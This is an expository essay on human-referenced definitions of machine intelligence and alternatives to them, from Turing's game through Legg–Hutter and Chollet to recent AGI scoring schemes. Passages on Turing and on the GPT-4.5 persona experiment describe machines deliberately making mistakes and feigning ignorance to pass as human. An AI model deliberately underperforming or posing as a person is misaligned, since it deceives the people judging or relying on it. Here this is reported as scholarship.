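# Human definitions of intelligence as a target for AI, and whether they hold back systems that could surpass people

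## What it means to define machine intelligence by human intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do things that require intelligence in a person, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or planning a journey. Researchers do not agree on what intelligence is, so they have mostly described their goal by comparing it to human abilities. The usual terms reflect this. Narrow AI means a system that does one task or a few, however well. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with broad ability, usually AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms people on nearly all such tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a critique of this scale, points out that it ranks narrow systems as subhuman even where they excel at their tasks.

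Some researchers argue that defining machine intelligence by human intelligence restricts what machines can become. If the target is a person, they say, nobody will look for abilities that no person has, and work may slow once a machine matches people. Alan Turing, the British mathematician, raised this objection to his own proposal in 1950, six years before the workshop at which researchers debated what to call their field. Others argue that human ability is the only broad intelligence anyone has studied closely, and therefore the only target anyone can state, measure and use.

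### Turing's game

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question of whether machines can think, but replaced it with a game within a paragraph. He wrote that answering the question from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would mean settling it by something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd.

In Turing's game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Most later versions leave out the man and woman and have the interrogator identify the human. Because the messages are typed, a machine isn't at a disadvantage for lacking skin or a voice. The questions can cover almost any subject, and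 Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet, an addition problem and a chess endgame.

Turing's imitation game judges a machine by how closely its answers resemble a person's, not by whether they are correct or how it produced them. In his sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after a pause of about thirty seconds, gets 105621. The correct total is 105721. Turing did not comment on the error there, but later in the paper he explained that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because accuracy would give it away.

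Turing acknowledged that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does", and he called this objection to the imitation game a very strong one. He replied that if a machine can nevertheless play the game well, the objection need not trouble us. That reply covers only the machines that pass, and leaves open whether a machine that fails can think.

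Throughout his paper, Turing called his proposal a game. Commentators renamed it the Turing test and read it as an operational definition of intelligence (one that defines intelligence by a procedure for measuring it). *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* criticizes this reading, which goes further than Turing did.

### The seagull test

Forty years later, the psychologist Robert French (1990) turned Turing's concession into a fable in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*. It is set on a Nordic island whose people know of no flying animal except the seagull. Two philosophers there try to define flight. They reject moving through the air because a tossed pebble does that, staying aloft because clouds and kites do that, and having wings and feathers because penguins have both. They give up on a definition and adopt the Seagull Test. They track a real seagull on one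 radar screen and the candidate machine on another, run any experiment they like, and certify the machine as flying only if they can never tell the two apart. They add that failing the test doesn't prove a machine can't fly.

French imagined philosophers on an island who devise a test for flight that only detects flying the way a Nordic seagull flies. Helicopters and jets would fail it, as would bats, beetles, albatrosses and possibly seagulls from other islands. French thought the Turing test was similarly limited to detecting human intelligence.

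Resemblance to human intelligence, the one known example, can be enough to establish that a machine is intelligent without being necessary for intelligence. French accepted that resemblance is enough, and believed that any machine that passed Turing's test would be intelligent. He also complained that the test doesn't measure degrees of intelligence, although spiders, sparrows, dogs and eight-year-olds plainly differ by degree.

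French also made a bolder claim that has held up less well: only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass the Turing test. He argued that an interrogator can always probe the associations that a human life leaves behind. The interrogator could ask both candidates to rate "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear, and identify the machine by comparing their ratings with those of people polled the day before. Ten years later, French (2000) still thought that a machine would have to duplicate a human being in body, social life and behaviour before it could pass. Then Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 five-minute games in which each interrogator talked to a person and a machine side by side. One of the machines was GPT-4.5, a large language model, which is a system trained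 on very large amounts of text to produce more of it. When instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang, it persuaded interrogators that it was the human 73% of the time. This does not refute French outright, because the experiment did not include his polled rating games and interrogators made small talk in 61% of games. But GPT-4.5 seems to have picked up many human associations from human writing alone.

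The fable is about recognising flight, and it leaves open a question that matters more for the present dispute, which is whether a bad test would stop the islanders from building things that fly. They might build a jet anyway and merely decline to certify it. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford went further and argued that the test was "actively harmful" as a goal for research. Their evidence is the history of aviation. Inventors spent centuries on beaks, feathers and flapping. Progress came when the Wright brothers separated the problems of lift, stability, control and power-to-weight ratio, and solved them one at a time using unbirdlike devices such as box kites and launch catapults. Engineers worked out the airfoil from experiments with artificial flyers, and only afterwards could anyone recognise one in a gull's wing.

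Hayes and Ford grant that copying birds made sense when people knew almost nothing about flight, and that aeronautical engineers still look to birds for ideas. The Wrights had an advantage that AI researchers may lack, because they could define success without mentioning birds, as a machine carrying a person through the air under control. The islanders in French's parable needed the seagull because they could find no such definition. French suggested that philosophers of AI might need a theory of intelligence and not just a test, but admitted that the elements of such a theory were still in dispute. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter have since proposed one candidate, which scores an agent across all computable environments without reference to humans.

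### Level, likeness and relevance

"Human" has three senses in these definitions. A system is human-level if it performs as well as people on a stated set of tasks, whatever its method. It is human-like if it resembles people in behaviour, reasoning or internal representation, whatever its level of performance. A task is human-relevant if getting it done is useful to people, whether or not any person can do it.

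How capable a machine is and how closely it resembles a person are separate questions. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat Garry Kasparov, the best human player, in 1997, but it would not have fooled anybody in conversation. Among the baselines in Jones and Bergen's experiment, ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, passed for the human in 23% of its games, while GPT-4o, a far more capable system, did so in 21%. GPT-4.5 fell from 73% to 36% when the experimenters left out the persona and told it only to convince the interrogator that it was human, though its knowledge was the same in both conditions. The interrogators mostly justified their verdicts by style and the flow of the conversation, and among their more accurate reasons was that a witness did not know something any AI should know. A model therefore does better in this test by feigning ignorance, much as Turing expected a machine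 to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

Some definitions of machine intelligence require a machine to resemble a person, while others require it to perform at a human level. They treat better-than-human performance differently, and much of the dispute is about this difference. A machine that does much better than a person fails if the goal is to be indistinguishable from one, but if the goal is to do at least as well as a person, it succeeds and may keep improving. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition treats human performance as a minimum and selects tasks by their economic value to people, but it doesn't require the systems to resemble people.

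A task can be important even if humans can't do it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of intelligence by whether they cover anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything humans can do that is important. Its example is echolocation, which many animals do well and people do not. A definition that covers anything important includes echolocation if somebody needs it, while one that covers only what humans can do always excludes it.

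Even researchers who try to avoid human bias can still measure intelligence against people. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, contend that current language models already qualify as generally intelligent if the comparisons are fair and avoid "anthropocentric biases", a phrase quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. As Johnson reports for their university, they hold that general intelligence requires neither perfection nor mastery of every task, and that it need not follow the human model. Yet they still grade the evidence by things people do, from adequate conversation through olympiad gold medals to revolutionary scientific discovery. The critic Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objects that success on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) does not by itself amount to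 generality. François Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, deliberately keeps the human frame of reference.

### Two ways of being narrow

People who call a target "too narrow" may mean either of two nearly opposite things.

One complaint, that AI systems do too few tasks, made the term AGI popular. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, researchers adopted the term in the late 1990s and early 2000s because they felt that people working on projects such as Deep Blue had lost sight of the goal of building broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, saw the term as an insult to everyone else in the field, and she points out that many of the supposedly narrow projects later advanced AI.

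The other complaint is that some definitions count only what people can do. Goldfeder and colleagues object on this ground, calling the standard of a well-educated adult "unnecessarily narrow". They also urge the field to embrace specialised systems and stop striving for generality. The two positions are consistent, because a specialised system can still surpass people, as a chess program far exceeds any human player. A machine that only matched an average adult at everything would be very broad but would add no ability that people lack.

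Hayes and Ford held the same two views thirty years ago. They thought it parochial to take human beings as the goal, since dogs plainly have cognition but would never win the imitation game. They also looked forward to owning several useful "idiot savants" to mow the lawn and prepare taxes. Rejecting human-centred definitions therefore does not by itself mean calling for broader machines, and the success of specialised systems is not evidence against using people as a yardstick.

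### How a definition could reach a system

A sentence in a charter can affect a machine only through what developers do, which is mostly training. In imitation learning, they train a system to reproduce recorded human behaviour. The first stage of training a language model is close to this, because the model learns to predict the next piece of a text that is mostly human writing. In reinforcement learning, developers reward the results of the system's actions, and actions that earned a reward become more likely. Turing described this principle in 1950 and tried it on a simple "child-machine", by his own account without much success. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which a system practises against or alongside copies of itself, so it can practise without human records.

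A human reference can enter at six points:

1. The choice of tasks, if developers pick only tasks that people already perform.
2. The training examples, if these are records of what people did.
3. The reward, if it depends on human approval and not on a measured result.
4. The language of reasoning, if a system has to work through its intermediate steps in words that people can read.
5. The tests, if the top mark is a human score or if people have to supply the right answers.
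6. Funding, if money or rights depend on reaching a human mark.

A good deal of money has depended on the meaning of "AGI". Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025. Microsoft kept the right to use OpenAI's technology first in its products until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, and a panel of experts would have to verify that declaration. Microsoft's rights to later models ran through 2032. The contract alone doesn't show whether this changed the models.

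In testable form, the claim is that a human reference constrains a system only if it changes at least one of those six things and the change lowers what the system can reach. Showing this requires a comparison, ideally with a system built from similar resources without the human reference. It also helps to know whether the reference limits what the system can ever reach or only delays it.

A definition of intelligence can be parochial without holding back the systems people build. Hayes and Ford themselves report that machine vision researchers had set the Turing test aside, and that engineers were putting AI techniques into cameras, copiers and cars without considering it. The harm they describe in these cases is that such work often wasn't called AI, which may have lost the field credit and perhaps grants but did not make the cameras worse.

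The persona in Jones and Bergen's experiment passes the first half but fails the second. The instruction made GPT-4.5 more human-like, and the game rewarded hiding its knowledge, but that knowledge was still available without the instruction. Training is more worrying, because a model trained from the start only on the small talk of introverted young people might never have acquired the knowledge, and no change of prompt would supply it.

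## Universal intelligence, a measure without a human reference

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence with a formula that makes no mention of people. French's islanders lacked a similarly general definition of flight.

Legg and Hutter thought it "far too limited and anthropocentric" to call a machine intelligent only when it shows what we would call intelligence in a person, because machines can have senses, speeds and surroundings quite unlike ours. IQ scores don't solve this problem. They rank one person against others, which means little if some machines outperform others by many orders of magnitude and next year's machines outperform them all. Using IQ tests also assumes that the test-taker can do more than answer IQ questions. That is a safe assumption about a person, or even an ape, but in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program that could pass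 IQ tests, and such a program may be next to useless at anything else.

Legg and Hutter still began with human definitions of intelligence. They collected about 70 from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula expresses that definition mathematically.

### The formula, term by term

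An agent, written π, is any rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment, written μ, returns an observation and a numerical reward after each action. The reward takes the place of instructions, since nobody can explain a goal in words to a dog or an arbitrary program.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, keeping the dollar if it is right. Always guessing one head wins half the rounds if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an agent may do better by noticing the bias and changing its guess. Chess and almost any other problem can also be described as an agent acting in an environment for reward.

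The agent's score V in an environment is its expected total reward. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so the total stays finite however long the agent runs. They otherwise allow every environment a computer could simulate, including random ones.

There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally. (Legg and Hutter give this as their reason why the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which assumes equal weights, does not apply.) They give simpler environments more weight. The complexity of an environment, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some chosen computer, which they call the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop prints it, while a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have a very high one. Each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2 to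 the power of minus K. An agent's universal intelligence is the weighted sum of its scores:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They defend the razor partly by pointing to intelligence tests for people. The expected answer to an IQ question that gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and asks for the next number is 10, although a polynomial that fits the same four numbers continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decision makers across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the definition. Any other weights would still rest on an assumption that *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out, that performance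 in very different environments can be placed on a single scale.

The formula ranks Deep Blue very low because it can only play chess. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, scores highest. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each as the formula does, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. Human performance is neither the maximum nor a reference point on this scale. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would rank, but they suspected that human brains are rather specialised for human senses and that a person might not score much above some learning algorithms.

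### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

Suppose there were only three environments and two agents. Agent A is perfect in the first environment and useless in the others. Agent B is mediocre in the first and perfect in the other two.

| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | K on machine 1 | Weight | K on machine 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 10 | 0.001 |
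| Second | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.031 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.001 | 5 | 0.031 |

On machine 1, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.125 + 0.031 + 0.001, or about 0.157, so A ranks as more intelligent. On machine 2, A scores about 0.001 and B about 0.28, which reverses the ranking even though the agents and environments behave exactly as before.

A reference machine is in effect a programming language, and a task that takes a long program in one language may take a single command in another. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a machine resembling the language Lisp would favour environments built from lists, while one resembling Prolog would favour environments built from logical rules.

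A theorem limits how much K can differ between two universal machines. Either machine can run the other's programs if it is first given a translator, so the difference is at most the length of the longer translator. That limit is reassuring for most uses of K, but here K is in an exponent, so even a small difference matters. The largest change in the toy case is eight bits, which is tiny for a program length but changes a weight by a factor of 256.

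Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be, using a slightly broader class of environments. A reference machine can put nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI, which is optimal under its own reference machine, then scores almost 0, while an agent that starts with a different action scores almost 1. They also proved that for any computable policy, even doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had already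 observed that, with a suitable reference machine, a single environment can determine an agent's score almost completely.

In pure prediction, experience largely corrects a bad starting point. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, because with enough data the predictions come out the same. An agent may not recover this way, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes, while a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed.

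Leike and Hutter exploit this difference with what they call a dogmatic prior. They pick any computable policy and give almost all the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. With those weights, AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects a modest reward from doing so, and therefore never gets evidence that the punishment isn't real. If the policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and misses the rest, AIXI will do the same and perform worse than if it had guessed by tossing a coin.

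Nobody would choose such a machine for a real test, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural one would be. Müller tried to define one by rating universal machines against each other, based on how short a program each needs to imitate the rest, and looking for ratings that stay stable, but no stable ratings exist. Another idea is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some trusted machine, but then somebody has to choose the trusted machine. The 2015 results therefore mean that somebody has to judge what counts as "sensible" from outside the formula, but they don't show that two sensible machines would give very different assessments of two sensible agents.

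### Easy environments and unlimited time

The weights also fall steeply as complexity rises. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimated that the sixteen or so environments with a K of 4 or less would carry about 95% of the weight, leaving 5% for the infinitely many others. An agent that did well in complex environments but badly in these simple ones would score low. Many of the simplest environments don't test anything, such as one that always gives the same reward whatever the agent does.

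An environment with a high K can still be easy, so giving more weight to complex environments doesn't readily solve the problem. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment that is simple except after one particular sequence of actions. Its program is long, but almost every agent will miss the hard part and find the environment easy.

Also, no program can compute K in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest, one would have to know what every shorter program eventually does, and some of them never stop.

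The formula also leaves out how much computing an agent needs. A gigantic table of ready-made answers scores the same as a clever algorithm that gives those answers. Leike and Hutter prove that such a table could come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by listing what AIXI would do for enough of the opening steps. Legg and Hutter defend this by arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They do count how quickly an agent learns from its observations, but not how long it computes between them. This is consistent as a definition, but everyone who builds a real system has to work with limited computing power.

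### Tests that somebody could run

The C-test, the first usable test of this kind, predates the formula. In 1998, Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado asked people for the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), graded by a computable variant of K that counts running time as well as program length. People's scores correlated highly with their IQ scores. But the C-test only requires prediction, so it provides little evidence about planning or exploring. After Sanghi and Dowe's program did well on IQ tests, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accepted that they could not claim the C-test covered all of intelligence.

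Their 2010 paper proposes a more ambitious "anytime" test for people, animals, machines or extraterrestrials. The test adapts to the examinee's level, and the examiner can stop it at any moment and get a rough score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. They keep only environments in which the agent's actions can always still affect its reward. They replace K with program length plus the logarithm of the environment's longest response time over a fixed number of steps. This makes the score computable, but the reference machine, the number of environments and the number of steps become explicit settings. They expect the choice of machine to matter less as the numbers of environments and steps grow.

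Legg and Veness describe a related experiment by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in 2011, which used randomly generated worlds of three, six or nine states. People did no better than Q-learning, a textbook algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. Legg and Veness suspected that the random structure of these worlds suited algorithms better than people, and did not conclude that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. They may well be right, but they were using human performance to check a test that was meant to work without a human reference.

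Their own test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, avoids calculating K. It generates programs at random, one symbol at a time, so shorter programs turn up more often and automatically count for more. They used BF, a minimal programming language with eight commands, as the reference machine and added a ninth command for randomness. They discarded programs that ran too long. They also ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

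They ran most of the agents on 10,000 sampled programs. In episodes of 100,000 cycles, the agents finished in the expected order. The random agent scored lowest, followed by an agent that only tracks each action's average reward, then three forms of Q-learning, and finally MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. In shorter episodes MC-AIXI did worse against the others because it learned slowly, so the ranking depended partly on episode length. Minor changes to BF did not qualitatively change the results.

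This is decent evidence that the formula can yield a working test, but weaker evidence that the test measures intelligence. The winner approximated the agent that the formula defines as best, and Veness had led its development. Legg and Veness also acknowledged that they had tried only one reference machine, so they had a single data point on the question that worried them most.

Later attempts to fix the measure have mostly replaced one difficulty with another. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) replaces the weighted sum with direct comparisons between agents, using a device from mathematical logic that determines which sets of environments count as large. By its own account, these comparisons are harder to compute than the original measure. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) uses a finite list of weighted tasks instead, which makes the measure computable, but someone must first choose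 the tasks and weights. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) revives the C-test in a version referenced to large language models.

The formula shows that human ability is not the only broad target anyone can state. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses it as a continuous scale from AGI through superintelligence to AIXI, which works even though nobody can compute it. Chollet rejects the measure and openly keeps the human reference. A test, however, needs an actual reference machine. If that machine is to be complicated, Legg and Veness would prefer one that resembles the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics. Agents would then score well by handling problems common in our surroundings, and the people who wrote the machine would have decided which problems those are.

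## The case for a human frame of reference

Even Legg and Hutter's formula requires someone to choose which problems count. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that researchers should make such choices openly and choose problems that matter to people.

Chollet, then at Google, was unhappy with how his field measured progress. Laboratories were publicising matches between their programs and champion players as steps towards general intelligence. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but within days of its public release weaker players found ways to beat it reliably. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Chollet argued that developers can "buy" skill at any task they know in advance, by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough data. We take good chess as a sign of intelligence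 in a person because nobody is born knowing chess, so the person must have learned it using abilities that are useful for other things too. Chollet thought it "overly anthropocentric" to assume the same of a machine, so he was aware of human bias when he went on to defend a human frame of reference.

### How specialised people are

Chollet starts from the claim that intelligence can be measured only over some scope, meaning a stated set of tasks. If human intelligence could cope with any task, the choice of scope would matter less, and copying the brain might be the shortest route to AI. Psychologists find a general factor, *g*, in human test results, because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others. But test designers leave out tasks that people can't do, so *g* can't show whether human ability extends beyond human tasks.

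Chollet compares *g* with physical fitness. If we tested people on sprinting, marathons, swimming and sit-ups, we would expect the results to correlate, and we could call the common factor general fitness. Human bodies evolved for running on the savanna and can also climb Everest and play basketball, but even the fittest person alive would die at once on the surface of Venus or in most of the universe. Chollet thinks the human mind is general in the same limited way.

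His most telling evidence is that people shown a small number of points on a page can quickly find close to the shortest round trip through all of them. When asked for the longest trip instead, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest point next. The two problems look almost the same, but only finding a short route resembles something our ancestors had to do. People can also pack shapes together well in two dimensions, much less well in three, and effectively not at all in four.

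Because human intelligence is specialised, Chollet concludes that aiming for intelligence in some absolute sense is a mistake and that researchers have to pick a scope. He writes that the only scope they can usefully work on and test "at this time" is the tasks that matter to people, so a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary".

The last step goes too far. The argument shows that researchers need some scope and that the human one was the most practical in 2019, but not that they need the human one. His own example counts against this, because it shows that we can assess performance on at least some tasks that we do badly ourselves. People are bad at finding the longest route, but anyone can add up the lengths of two routes and see which is longer.

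Chollet could reply that the longest route is still human-relevant if somebody wants to know it. That makes his claim more plausible but much less restrictive, because it then covers every useful task that no person can do. His rules for comparing a machine with a person are stricter, since they require both to be able to learn the same tasks, which excludes tasks that people cannot learn. Much of the disagreement over his conclusion depends on whether one has the broader or the narrower scope in mind.

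He defends the human frame of reference as a place to start measuring, which is a weaker claim than the word "necessary" suggests. He accepts that very different intelligences could exist and be valuable. He sees no reason to think human efficiency is an upper bound, and thinks we may build systems that learn better than people or over a broader scope.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. For a system *IS*, his formula is:

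$$I_{IS,scope} = \underset{T \in scope}{Avg}\left[\omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \, \frac{GD_{IS,T,C}}{P_{IS,T} + E_{IS,T,C}}\right]$$

*T* is a task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value someone places on solving it. *C* is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and the formula weights each course by its probability, *P_C*. A system that only sometimes reaches the required level therefore scores lower.

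The fraction does most of the work. Chollet measures all three of its terms against the length of the shortest program that solves the task:

- Prior knowledge, *P* with the subscripts *IS* and *T*, is the share of that program that the system already contains before training.
- Experience, *E*, adds up the relevant information in each training step that the system has not yet absorbed. A slow learner that needs the same lesson ten times accumulates more experience than a fast learner that needs it once.
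- Generalisation difficulty, *GD*, is the share of the solution that remains to be worked out, even given the initial system and the simplest program that handles every training example. (Chollet describes it in words as the share "explained" by these, but his formula gives the share left over, and his argument needs that reading.)

Suppose three systems learn a card game until they all play equally well. A learns from one pass through some practice games. B has to go through the same games several times. C hardly practises, because its programmers wrote most of the winning strategy into it. With invented numbers, and with the task's value and required skill both set to 1:

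| System | Prior knowledge | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | about 0.05 |

A match between these systems would reveal no difference, but by Chollet's measure, A is twice as intelligent as B and about twenty times as intelligent as C. Scoring a system over many tasks would mean repeating the calculation for each task and averaging the results.

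Only the list of tasks and the values ω tie the formula to people. When the aim is to measure human-like intelligence, Chollet gives no value to tasks irrelevant to human experience. Someone who rejects the human frame could keep the formula and change the list. Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, relies on the length of the shortest program, which nobody can compute in general. Chollet hoped researchers would find computable approximations.

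For a fair comparison, he also fixes the level of skill in advance, such as a human expert's, and asks which system reaches it with less experience. A system gets no credit for exceeding that level, so a machine could play a game far better than any person and still rate as less intelligent than a child who learned it in an afternoon. This is reasonable as a claim about learning, but anyone interested in what a machine can do will also want to know how well it plays.

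### Core knowledge

Prior knowledge is hard to measure, so Chollet recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. If one of them is a person, we need to know what people start with. He relies on a theory from developmental psychology called core knowledge, which lists four sets of assumptions that people seem to be born with:

1. Objects hold together, persist, and affect each other only by contact.
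2. Some objects are agents that pursue goals.
3. Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
4. Space has distances, directions, and insides and outsides.

A test on this basis may assume these four kinds of knowledge but nothing that people learn later, such as language, arrows, the concept of a cat, or chess. Chollet built his test, ARC, this way. A machine with no notion of an object would be at a disadvantage on such a test, while one with extra knowledge of the tasks would have an unfair advantage. Other animals, especially other primates, share most of core knowledge, so this frame of reference is less narrowly human than it sounds.

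But Chollet also recommends that developers build core knowledge into general AI systems, which would make humans the reference for the machine's design as well as for the test. He argues that learning from data always requires assumptions, and that ours let us learn human tasks so quickly. This seems right for human tasks, but it gives less support for building the same assumptions into a machine meant for four-dimensional problems, since Chollet himself thinks we can't solve those because we rely on perception.

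### Counting jobs

Other human-based definitions mostly measure what a system can do, regardless of how it learned. According to Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, Nils Nilsson, one of the leading figures in AI, proposed in 2005 to replace the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs they can do. Nilsson's lecture slides from 2008 list meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer among the sample jobs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, quotes a similar idea from 1997, in one of the earliest definitions of AGI. That definition describes systems usable in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence.

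The employment test has several advantages. A receptionist's job combines many tasks, so a program is less likely to pass with a single trick, and employers already have ways to tell whether someone is doing the job. A machine doesn't have to resemble a person or work like one. The test also includes physical work, which many later definitions leave out. Its weakness is that it lists only human jobs, so a machine makes no progress on Nilsson's scale by doing a task that no person can do.

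### Levels and percentiles

Morris and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind described AGI as AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks, and proposed levels on the way there and beyond. They rate performance separately from generality. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists the levels of performance above "No AI":

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
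- Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

A program for one game can rank high on performance and still be narrow. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that the general systems of around 2024 reached only the "Emerging" level.

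One of the framework's principles is to judge capabilities and ignore the processes behind them, so it asks for human-level performance without asking for human likeness. It also treats AGI as a path with several stages, and human-level performance is a milestone on that path. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize the framework for allowing only "narrow" and "general", and that they propose five degrees of generality instead. The top rating also lacks detail, because any two systems that outperform every person receive it, however far apart their abilities are.

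### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is much more detailed. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", the standard that Goldfeder and colleagues call unnecessarily narrow. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of test results by looking for groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. Most major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this theory to some extent.

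Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the theory into ten components, each worth 10% of an "AGI score", and describe tasks for each. One task for general knowledge asks what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. One for memory storage asks the system to recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation. They gave these scores to two of OpenAI's models:

| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
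|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reports a score of 58% for GPT-5. GPT-5 is no longer current, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still takes the scores for its frontier model from Hendrycks and colleagues, so newer scores may be scarce.

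The main advantage of this definition is that psychologists settled the list of abilities before the debate about AGI began. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a system therefore can't pass by excelling only at the abilities that suit it. Choosing the tasks and weights still took judgement, and a system that covers all ten areas may not cope with unfamiliar conditions.

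The weights are the easiest part to criticize. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new between sessions is generally intelligent, however many points it earns elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, warn that a system could score 90% and still have total "amnesia", and recommend publishing all ten scores. That is good advice, but it makes the overall percentage hard to justify.

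In 2019, Chollet had already warned against using psychologists' lists of human abilities as a strict template for AI. He also warned against counting abilities that people acquire, such as reading and writing, because developers can produce these with training data. By that standard, the points for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics are weak evidence of intelligence, and they make up 29 of GPT-5's 57 points and 18 of GPT-4's 27.

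Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, notes that tests designed to tell people apart can mislead when an AI system takes them. Sanghi and Dowe's IQ program is an example.

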